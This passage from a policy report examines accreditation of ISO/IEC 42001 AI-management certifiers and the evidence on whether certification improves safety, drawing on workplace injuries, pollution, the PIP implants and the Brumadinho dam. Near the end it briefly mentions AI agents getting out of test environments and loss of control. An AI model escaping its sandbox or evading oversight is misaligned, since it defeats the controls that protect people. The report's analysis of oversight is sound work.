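International recognition of AI accreditation is still incomplete. Although APAC (2026) counts AI management systems among its fields, ANAB's list of its own recognised fields, *International Recognition*, included quality, information security and anti-bribery in the summer of 2026, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Other countries' accreditation bodies therefore recognise ANAB's ability to assess management-system certifiers in general, but not specifically for AI.

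Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) suggests wording for laws and contracts that requires the accreditation body to belong to the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A government that used this wording in a rule on AI certificates would have to decide whether general recognition was enough.

Peer evaluation can reveal that an accreditation body skips witnessed audits or lets a certifier ignore deadlines. It is less likely to reveal a weakness that all the members share. If no accreditation body employs anyone who can judge a dangerous-capability test, the evaluators probably won't notice that ANAB lacks that expertise.

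### How the AI programmes developed

ANAB launched its AI programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. An undated ANSI article reports that 15 certification bodies had applied and a few were close to finishing. According to ANSI, certifiers in the programme must follow ANAB's Accreditation Rule 59 as well as the two AI standards. Such rules set out what ANAB requires for a particular standard and can vary the number of witnessed audits.

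UKAS started with a pilot. Six certifiers applied for the first phase, and UKAS planned to begin assessing them in the autumn (evidently 2024). It invited more to come forward by 30 June 2025. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were nearing the end of the process and another 12 were progressing. Its assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

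On 17 November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first certifier in the world to receive UKAS accreditation for AI management systems (BSI, 2025). UKAS describes BSI as the first to meet the requirements "under the UKAS process". ANAB had already accredited the American certifier Schellman when Anthropic announced its certificate ten months before BSI's announcement. In March 2026, BSI claimed to be the first to hold three accreditations at once.

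Other certifiers followed:

| Accreditation body | Certifier | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB | Schellman | By January 2025 |
| ANAB | DEKRA | Announced November 2025 |
| ANAB | DQS | Announced February 2026 |
| ANAB | BSI | Announced March 2026 |
| ANAB | Aprio | Effective 24 April 2026 |
| UKAS | BSI | Announced November 2025 |
| UKAS | ISOQAR | Reported March 2026 |
| UKAS | LRQA | By March 2026 |
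| UKAS | TUV UK | By June 2026 |

The dates come from the certifiers (DEKRA, 2025; DQS, 2026; LRQA) and from two trade press articles, Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The table lists eight certifiers, counting BSI once. The full number is probably higher, given how many had applied. UKAS has since ended the pilot and handed new applications to its normal operations team, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

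### Accreditations older than ISO/IEC 42006

Some of these accreditations predate ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation bodies could grant them under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and add their own AI criteria. According to Sartoretto, Canada's accreditation body used its pilot to decide what competence to require and what to look for in witnessed audits, and it now assesses new applicants against the published standard.

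ANAB's *Heads Up for Management Systems* includes a notice to certifiers about the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. When requirements change, ANAB's manual lets it choose how to move certifiers to the new ones, from a full assessment to a signed declaration that the certifier has made the necessary changes. ANAB allows declarations only when the changes have little effect, and it checks them at later assessments. A false declaration is grounds for suspension.

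An older accreditation therefore still has some value when a new standard appears. But a certificate issued before the change, such as Anthropic's, is little evidence of whether the auditors met the newer competence rules.

### Certificates without accreditation

A company can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, and some have. In its *Second call for expression of interest*, UKAS asked applicants how many non-accredited certificates they had already issued and in which countries. When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation, it warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked audit providers (BSI), though it competes with those providers.

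An unaccredited certificate isn't necessarily bad. New certifiers need clients before they can show an accreditation body how they work. IAS's *AC477* (2021) requires applicants to have at least one certified customer in each field they apply for, so their first certificates in a new field will be unaccredited.

ANAB has rules for upgrading such certificates. Once accredited, Corran may issue accredited certificates to the clients whose audits ANAB watched. Its other early clients must first pass a surveillance or recertification audit held after the accreditation date. Corran may not date any accredited certificate earlier than its own accreditation. These rules stop it from presenting old audits as though ANAB had been supervising them.

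Even an accredited certifier may issue some certificates outside its accreditation, and UKAS has a policy on the practice (UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation*). A buyer should look for the accreditation body's symbol on the certificate and check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. If a certificate is unaccredited, the buyer can rely only on the certifier's reputation and the evidence it publishes. These can be good grounds for trust. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, don't depend on accreditation, and METR publishes its reasoning. But most unaccredited certificates come with no such evidence, so a buyer has no independent reason to think the auditors were competent or impartial.

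### What the British government decided

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve quality in the wider AI assurance industry, which it estimated at 524 companies together worth about £1 billion in 2024. The options were professional certification or registration for individuals, certification of particular methods such as bias audits, and accreditation of whole firms. The government chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was "not yet mature enough" for the other two to deliver their full benefits.

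The government's concerns about accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods apply with more force to frontier AI. The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for assurance firms because their services differ so much. Because best practice is still developing, certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification could also make it harder for firms to update their methods. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, a summary from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the shortage of technical standards as the main drawback of accrediting firms.

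UKAS presented its AI programme as support for this roadmap, which is compatible with the roadmap's decision to put off accreditation. The government was considering accreditation for firms that might do anything from testing a model to reviewing its data, and it preferred to wait wherever there was no published standard to use. UKAS had such a standard, and was accrediting certifiers for one defined service, an audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

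In the meantime, it promised a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals, and £11 million for new assurance methods, including some for the risks of highly capable AI. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium's work on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to its work on innovation and measurement, according to the trade association techUK (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). The laboratory now has a Centre for AI Measurement, according to techUK's *One year on*. If this work produces reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, accreditation bodies will have a firmer basis for assessing certifiers.

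### Could accreditation cover catastrophic risk?

Accreditation shows that a certifier can audit against stated requirements. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* page similarly describes accreditation as oversight of those who check that requirements are fulfilled. An accreditation body could therefore attest to competence on catastrophic risk only if someone had defined that competence in writing and the body's assessors could recognise it.

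UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (June 2026) for the certifier TUV UK lists everything TUV UK may certify with UKAS's backing. The limits for quality management are specific. In the wood industry, for instance, TUV UK may certify companies that make doors and windows. For AI, the schedule lists only four roles for the client: developer, producer, provider and user. A company that sorts job applications and one that builds the world's most capable model can both be producers, so on paper the same accreditation covers both.

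UKAS could draw the limits more narrowly, as it already does for quality systems. It might add a category for frontier developers and open it only to certifiers that have shown they can judge capability tests and safeguards. It wouldn't have to wait for a new ISO standard, as the early AI accreditations show. ANAB could in principle add a similar requirement to Rule 59, because its staff can approve new accreditation rules after consulting the relevant committee members.

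This weakens the claim that accreditation has to wait for an international standard, but criteria are still needed. An accreditation body could specify what auditors must know about biological-weapons tests. To judge the results, though, auditors would also need a limit on how much help a model may give to someone building such a weapon, and an accreditation body has no obvious authority to set one.

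The assessors would also have to tell a good auditor of frontier AI from a poor one. During the pilot, UKAS developed competence criteria for its own assessment teams. It formed a technical advisory committee to define good AI certification, contracted specialists and invited more technical experts to apply. It also works with the AIQI Consortium, which ANAB has joined. The Canadian accreditation body revised its assessor training. These are sensible preparations for ordinary AI management systems. UKAS did not say in its announcement which fields its specialists come from, so it is unclear whether any of them has tested a frontier model or attacked its safeguards.

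Filling this gap would take fewer people than training the auditors. Only a handful of certifiers would ever audit frontier developers, and an accreditation body might need three or four experts to watch them. In Britain, UKAS could ask the AI Security Institute to lend some of its staff. The experts would have to be independent of both the certifier and the developer. At a witnessed audit they would still be observers, so they could not ask Pellow's engineers a question that Corran's auditors had missed. They would have a better chance of getting an answer if Pellow agreed to a visit afterwards.

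Even if a strict accreditation body found the experts, certifiers could avoid its requirements by going to a less strict competitor. If ANAB required specialist knowledge for frontier audits and IAS did not, Corran could get its accreditation from IAS, and Pellow would still have an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The members of Global Accreditation Cooperation could prevent this by agreeing on a common requirement for frontier audits and evaluating one another against it. They would first need peer evaluators who could judge the specialists.

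## What certification has achieved in other industries

Better-qualified assessors matter only if certification makes companies behave better. There seem to be no studies of this for ISO/IEC 42001, which is too new for anyone to have compared harm at certified and uncertified AI developers. Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, has mostly measured sales and profits, which are poor indicators of security breaches. The best evidence comes from studies of older standards on workplace safety, the environment and quality.

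Companies choose whether to apply for these certificates, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If careful companies apply more often, certified companies will look safer even if the certificate changed nothing. If companies with bad records apply to improve their image, a useful standard can look harmful.

### Injuries at work

OHSAS 18001 was the leading standard for managing workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. The law requires employers to answer the Bureau's survey, so the results don't depend on what managers think of their own systems.

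Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, discussed an early version of the study in LRQA's podcast *ISO 45001* (2022). He said that ten certifiers supplied the dates of just over 1,300 certifications. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. The others presumably lacked usable survey data, since the Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year.

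Safer workplaces sought certificates more often. In the early version, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would get certified within two years. To separate this from the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose a certified warehouse goes from ten injuries a year to seven, while a matched uncertified warehouse goes from ten to nine. Under this method, certification accounts for two of the three avoided injuries, because the uncertified warehouse avoided one without it.

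They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. This is good evidence, but not the "conclusive proof" that BSI, which sells such certificates, calls it, because matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. If a new safety director applied for a certificate and replaced the dangerous machines in the same year, the estimate would include the effect of both. Cottam acknowledges that the study doesn't show what certified workplaces did differently. The early version also found some reduction in the most severe cases, but the estimate was imprecise.

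*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), which covered 211 listed American manufacturers, also found better safety after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. That is encouraging for frontier AI developers, whose operations probably fit both descriptions.

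A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), is less favourable to certification. It used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 held certificates.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this simple comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. After allowing for sector and size, certified firms also had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

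The high figure for deaths at certified firms doesn't show that certification causes deaths. Certificates were more common in accident-prone industries, and a single survey can't show whether a firm's record improved after certification. The averages also appear to give every firm equal weight, so one death at a firm with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000. Six such deaths would produce the whole average for certified firms.

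### Pollution and product quality

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, requires a commitment to obey the law but sets no limit on pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash describe its monitoring and sanctions as weak. But they studied more than 3,000 American facilities with major air emissions and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

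Potoski and Prakash also examined how often certified plants broke clean-air rules. Of 3,709 plants, 151 held certificates by the end of 2001. The certified plants spent on average 11.4% of 2000 and 2001 in breach, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of plants that sought certificates, they estimated that certification reduced time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

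The adjustment first uses a plant's size, inspections, emissions and past breaches to predict whether it will seek a certificate. It then estimates the plant's later breaches, with a correction based on the first step. Plants with middling records were the most likely to apply, which may explain why the unadjusted comparison shows so little difference. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model, so the estimate is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold.

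Later research on ISO 14001 is divided. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental results directly. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference, one had mixed results, and one found that certification worsened energy efficiency. Several compared simple averages without allowing for other differences between companies. The 2025 study followed 512 multinationals from 2013 to 2022. Those that certified more of their operations used less energy per unit of output and emitted less greenhouse gas. One of the studies that found no significant difference, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had a management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years. It took account of improvements that firms had made before they adopted the system.

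*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, pairing those that adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Their injury rates also fell slightly, as Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues note. Matching makes it less likely that the adopters did better because they were stronger companies to begin with, but it can't rule out that their managers were more ambitious. Business survival is also an awkward measure for judging AI certification, because a frontier developer could prosper while exposing everyone else to more danger.

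### Holding a certificate without following the standard

These averages combine companies that changed how they work with companies that mainly produced documents. Aravind and Christmann distinguished between the two in a study of 72 American facilities. Overall, facilities certified to ISO 14001 did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not.

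Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their weak results in Spain. A company under public pressure can adopt a safety standard to look responsible while leaving its daily work largely unchanged, and frontier developers face a great deal of that pressure.

An auditor should catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but will find it harder to object when staff follow them without letting them affect any decision. Pellow AI, the invented frontier developer, could hold a risk meeting before every launch, keep perfect minutes and never change its plans. Its auditors could usefully ask which launch the process last delayed. If there was none, the models may all have been safe, or the meetings may be a formality.

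### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer that sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. EU law required it to have an outside assessor, known as a notified body, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection and certification company. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design documents and audited the quality system PIP used to make them. Although this assessment was mandatory rather than voluntary, much of the work was the same as in a management-system audit.

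For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. After reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010 and stopped sales of the implants.

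PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013 and died in 2019. TÜV Rheinland's liability has been much harder to settle. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that its auditors would have noticed the substitution if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Schmitt then lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but in 2020 that court accepted, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

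A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal again found the company negligent, but only for part of the period, which left out many claimants. Litigation over who should receive compensation continued afterwards. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it too.

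An auditor with no training in chemistry could have done the check that Schmitt described, which was to compare the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it made. At Pellow, an auditor could similarly compare the bills for computing power with the list of models the company says it has trained. A large unexplained bill could reveal a secret model even if the auditor understood nothing about the model itself.

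### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a mining waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. Brazilian rules required these technical declarations, which covered one structure and did not certify a management system. The case is therefore not direct evidence about ISO certification, but it shows what can go wrong when a company pays an outside expert to judge a catastrophic risk.

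Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, the strength of the structure divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the waste, well below the 1.3 that specialists had recommended, but they still signed the declaration that the dam was stable. Brazilian prosecutors published an email in which one of the engineers worried that the dam would not pass and expected Vale to press for a signature.

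The engineers had enough expertise to find the problem, but they treated 1.09 as acceptable under pressure from a client whose business mattered to their employer. Waiting for visible warnings would not have worked. A panel of experts commissioned by Vale's lawyers later concluded that the waste had suddenly turned liquid and that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress beforehand.

Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. In January 2020, state prosecutors had charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide and environmental crimes, and both companies with environmental crimes. The criminal case then moved to the federal courts, where it began again in 2023. A federal judge scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, so a verdict on the deaths is unlikely before they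 end. Victims' families and the municipality have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the first hearing took place in 2021. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says that its declarations complied with the rules in force.

### Why averages say little about catastrophes

Viswanathan and colleagues could measure a 20% reduction because workplace injuries are common. Deaths are much rarer. The Spanish firms averaged about 240 minor accidents for every fatal one, and that survey had opposite results for minor and fatal accidents.

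Common accidents can also have different causes from disasters. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. Handrails and protective boots reduce ordinary injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. An AI management system might likewise reduce biased answers and privacy leaks without making a loss of control less likely.

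A clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose ten frontier developers all hold certificates for five years and none causes a catastrophe. If each of these 50 developer-years is an independent trial with the same probability of catastrophe, *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, and lower for any higher *p*, so the 95% upper bound on each developer's annual risk is about 5.8%.

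| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Time this takes ten developers | 95% upper bound on the risk per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 years | 5.8% |
| 300 | 30 years | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 300 years | 0.1% |

Five years without a catastrophe at any of the ten companies would not rule out a risk of 5.8% per developer-year. At that level, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the companies would be about 45% each year. The 5.8% figure is an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower.

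The independence assumption makes the record look more informative than it is. Developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, five years provide only five trials, and the upper bound on the yearly risk rises to 45%. The risk also changes as models become more capable, so five safe years with weaker models might provide very little evidence about the sixth.

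Showing that certification had reduced the risk would be harder still. Suppose uncertified developers had a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and certification cut it by a fifth, as it seems to have done for injuries. A study with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 35,000 developer-years of data from certified developers and as many from uncertified ones.

Researchers could study near misses instead, such as AI agents getting out of a test environment. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that near misses may be frequent enough to count. Researchers would have to interpret the counts carefully, because a company with a good management system may find and report more incidents than a careless one. It would also help if independent investigators counted the incidents, using the same definition at every company.

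### "Certification was never meant to do that"

Certifiers can reasonably reply that a management-system audit relies on samples and the client's cooperation, and was not designed to uncover organised fraud or guarantee that a rare disaster won't happen. Cottam similarly notes that safety certificates don't require a company to achieve any particular level of performance. Financial audits also miss frauds, but few people think companies should stop having them. If certification prevents a fifth of injuries, it is well worth having even if it never prevents an explosion.

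The reply defends certification as it stands, but if it is right, certification leaves out most of what matters for catastrophic risk. An audit that isn't meant to detect deception depends on the developer being honest, which outsiders have to establish in some other way. And if the audit isn't meant to prevent rare disasters, neither the developer nor a government can cite the certificate as evidence that one is unlikely. Frontier auditors would face part of the same problem at the two lower assurance levels.

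After the PIP scandal, European lawmakers required notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples during these visits. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires regular unannounced audits.
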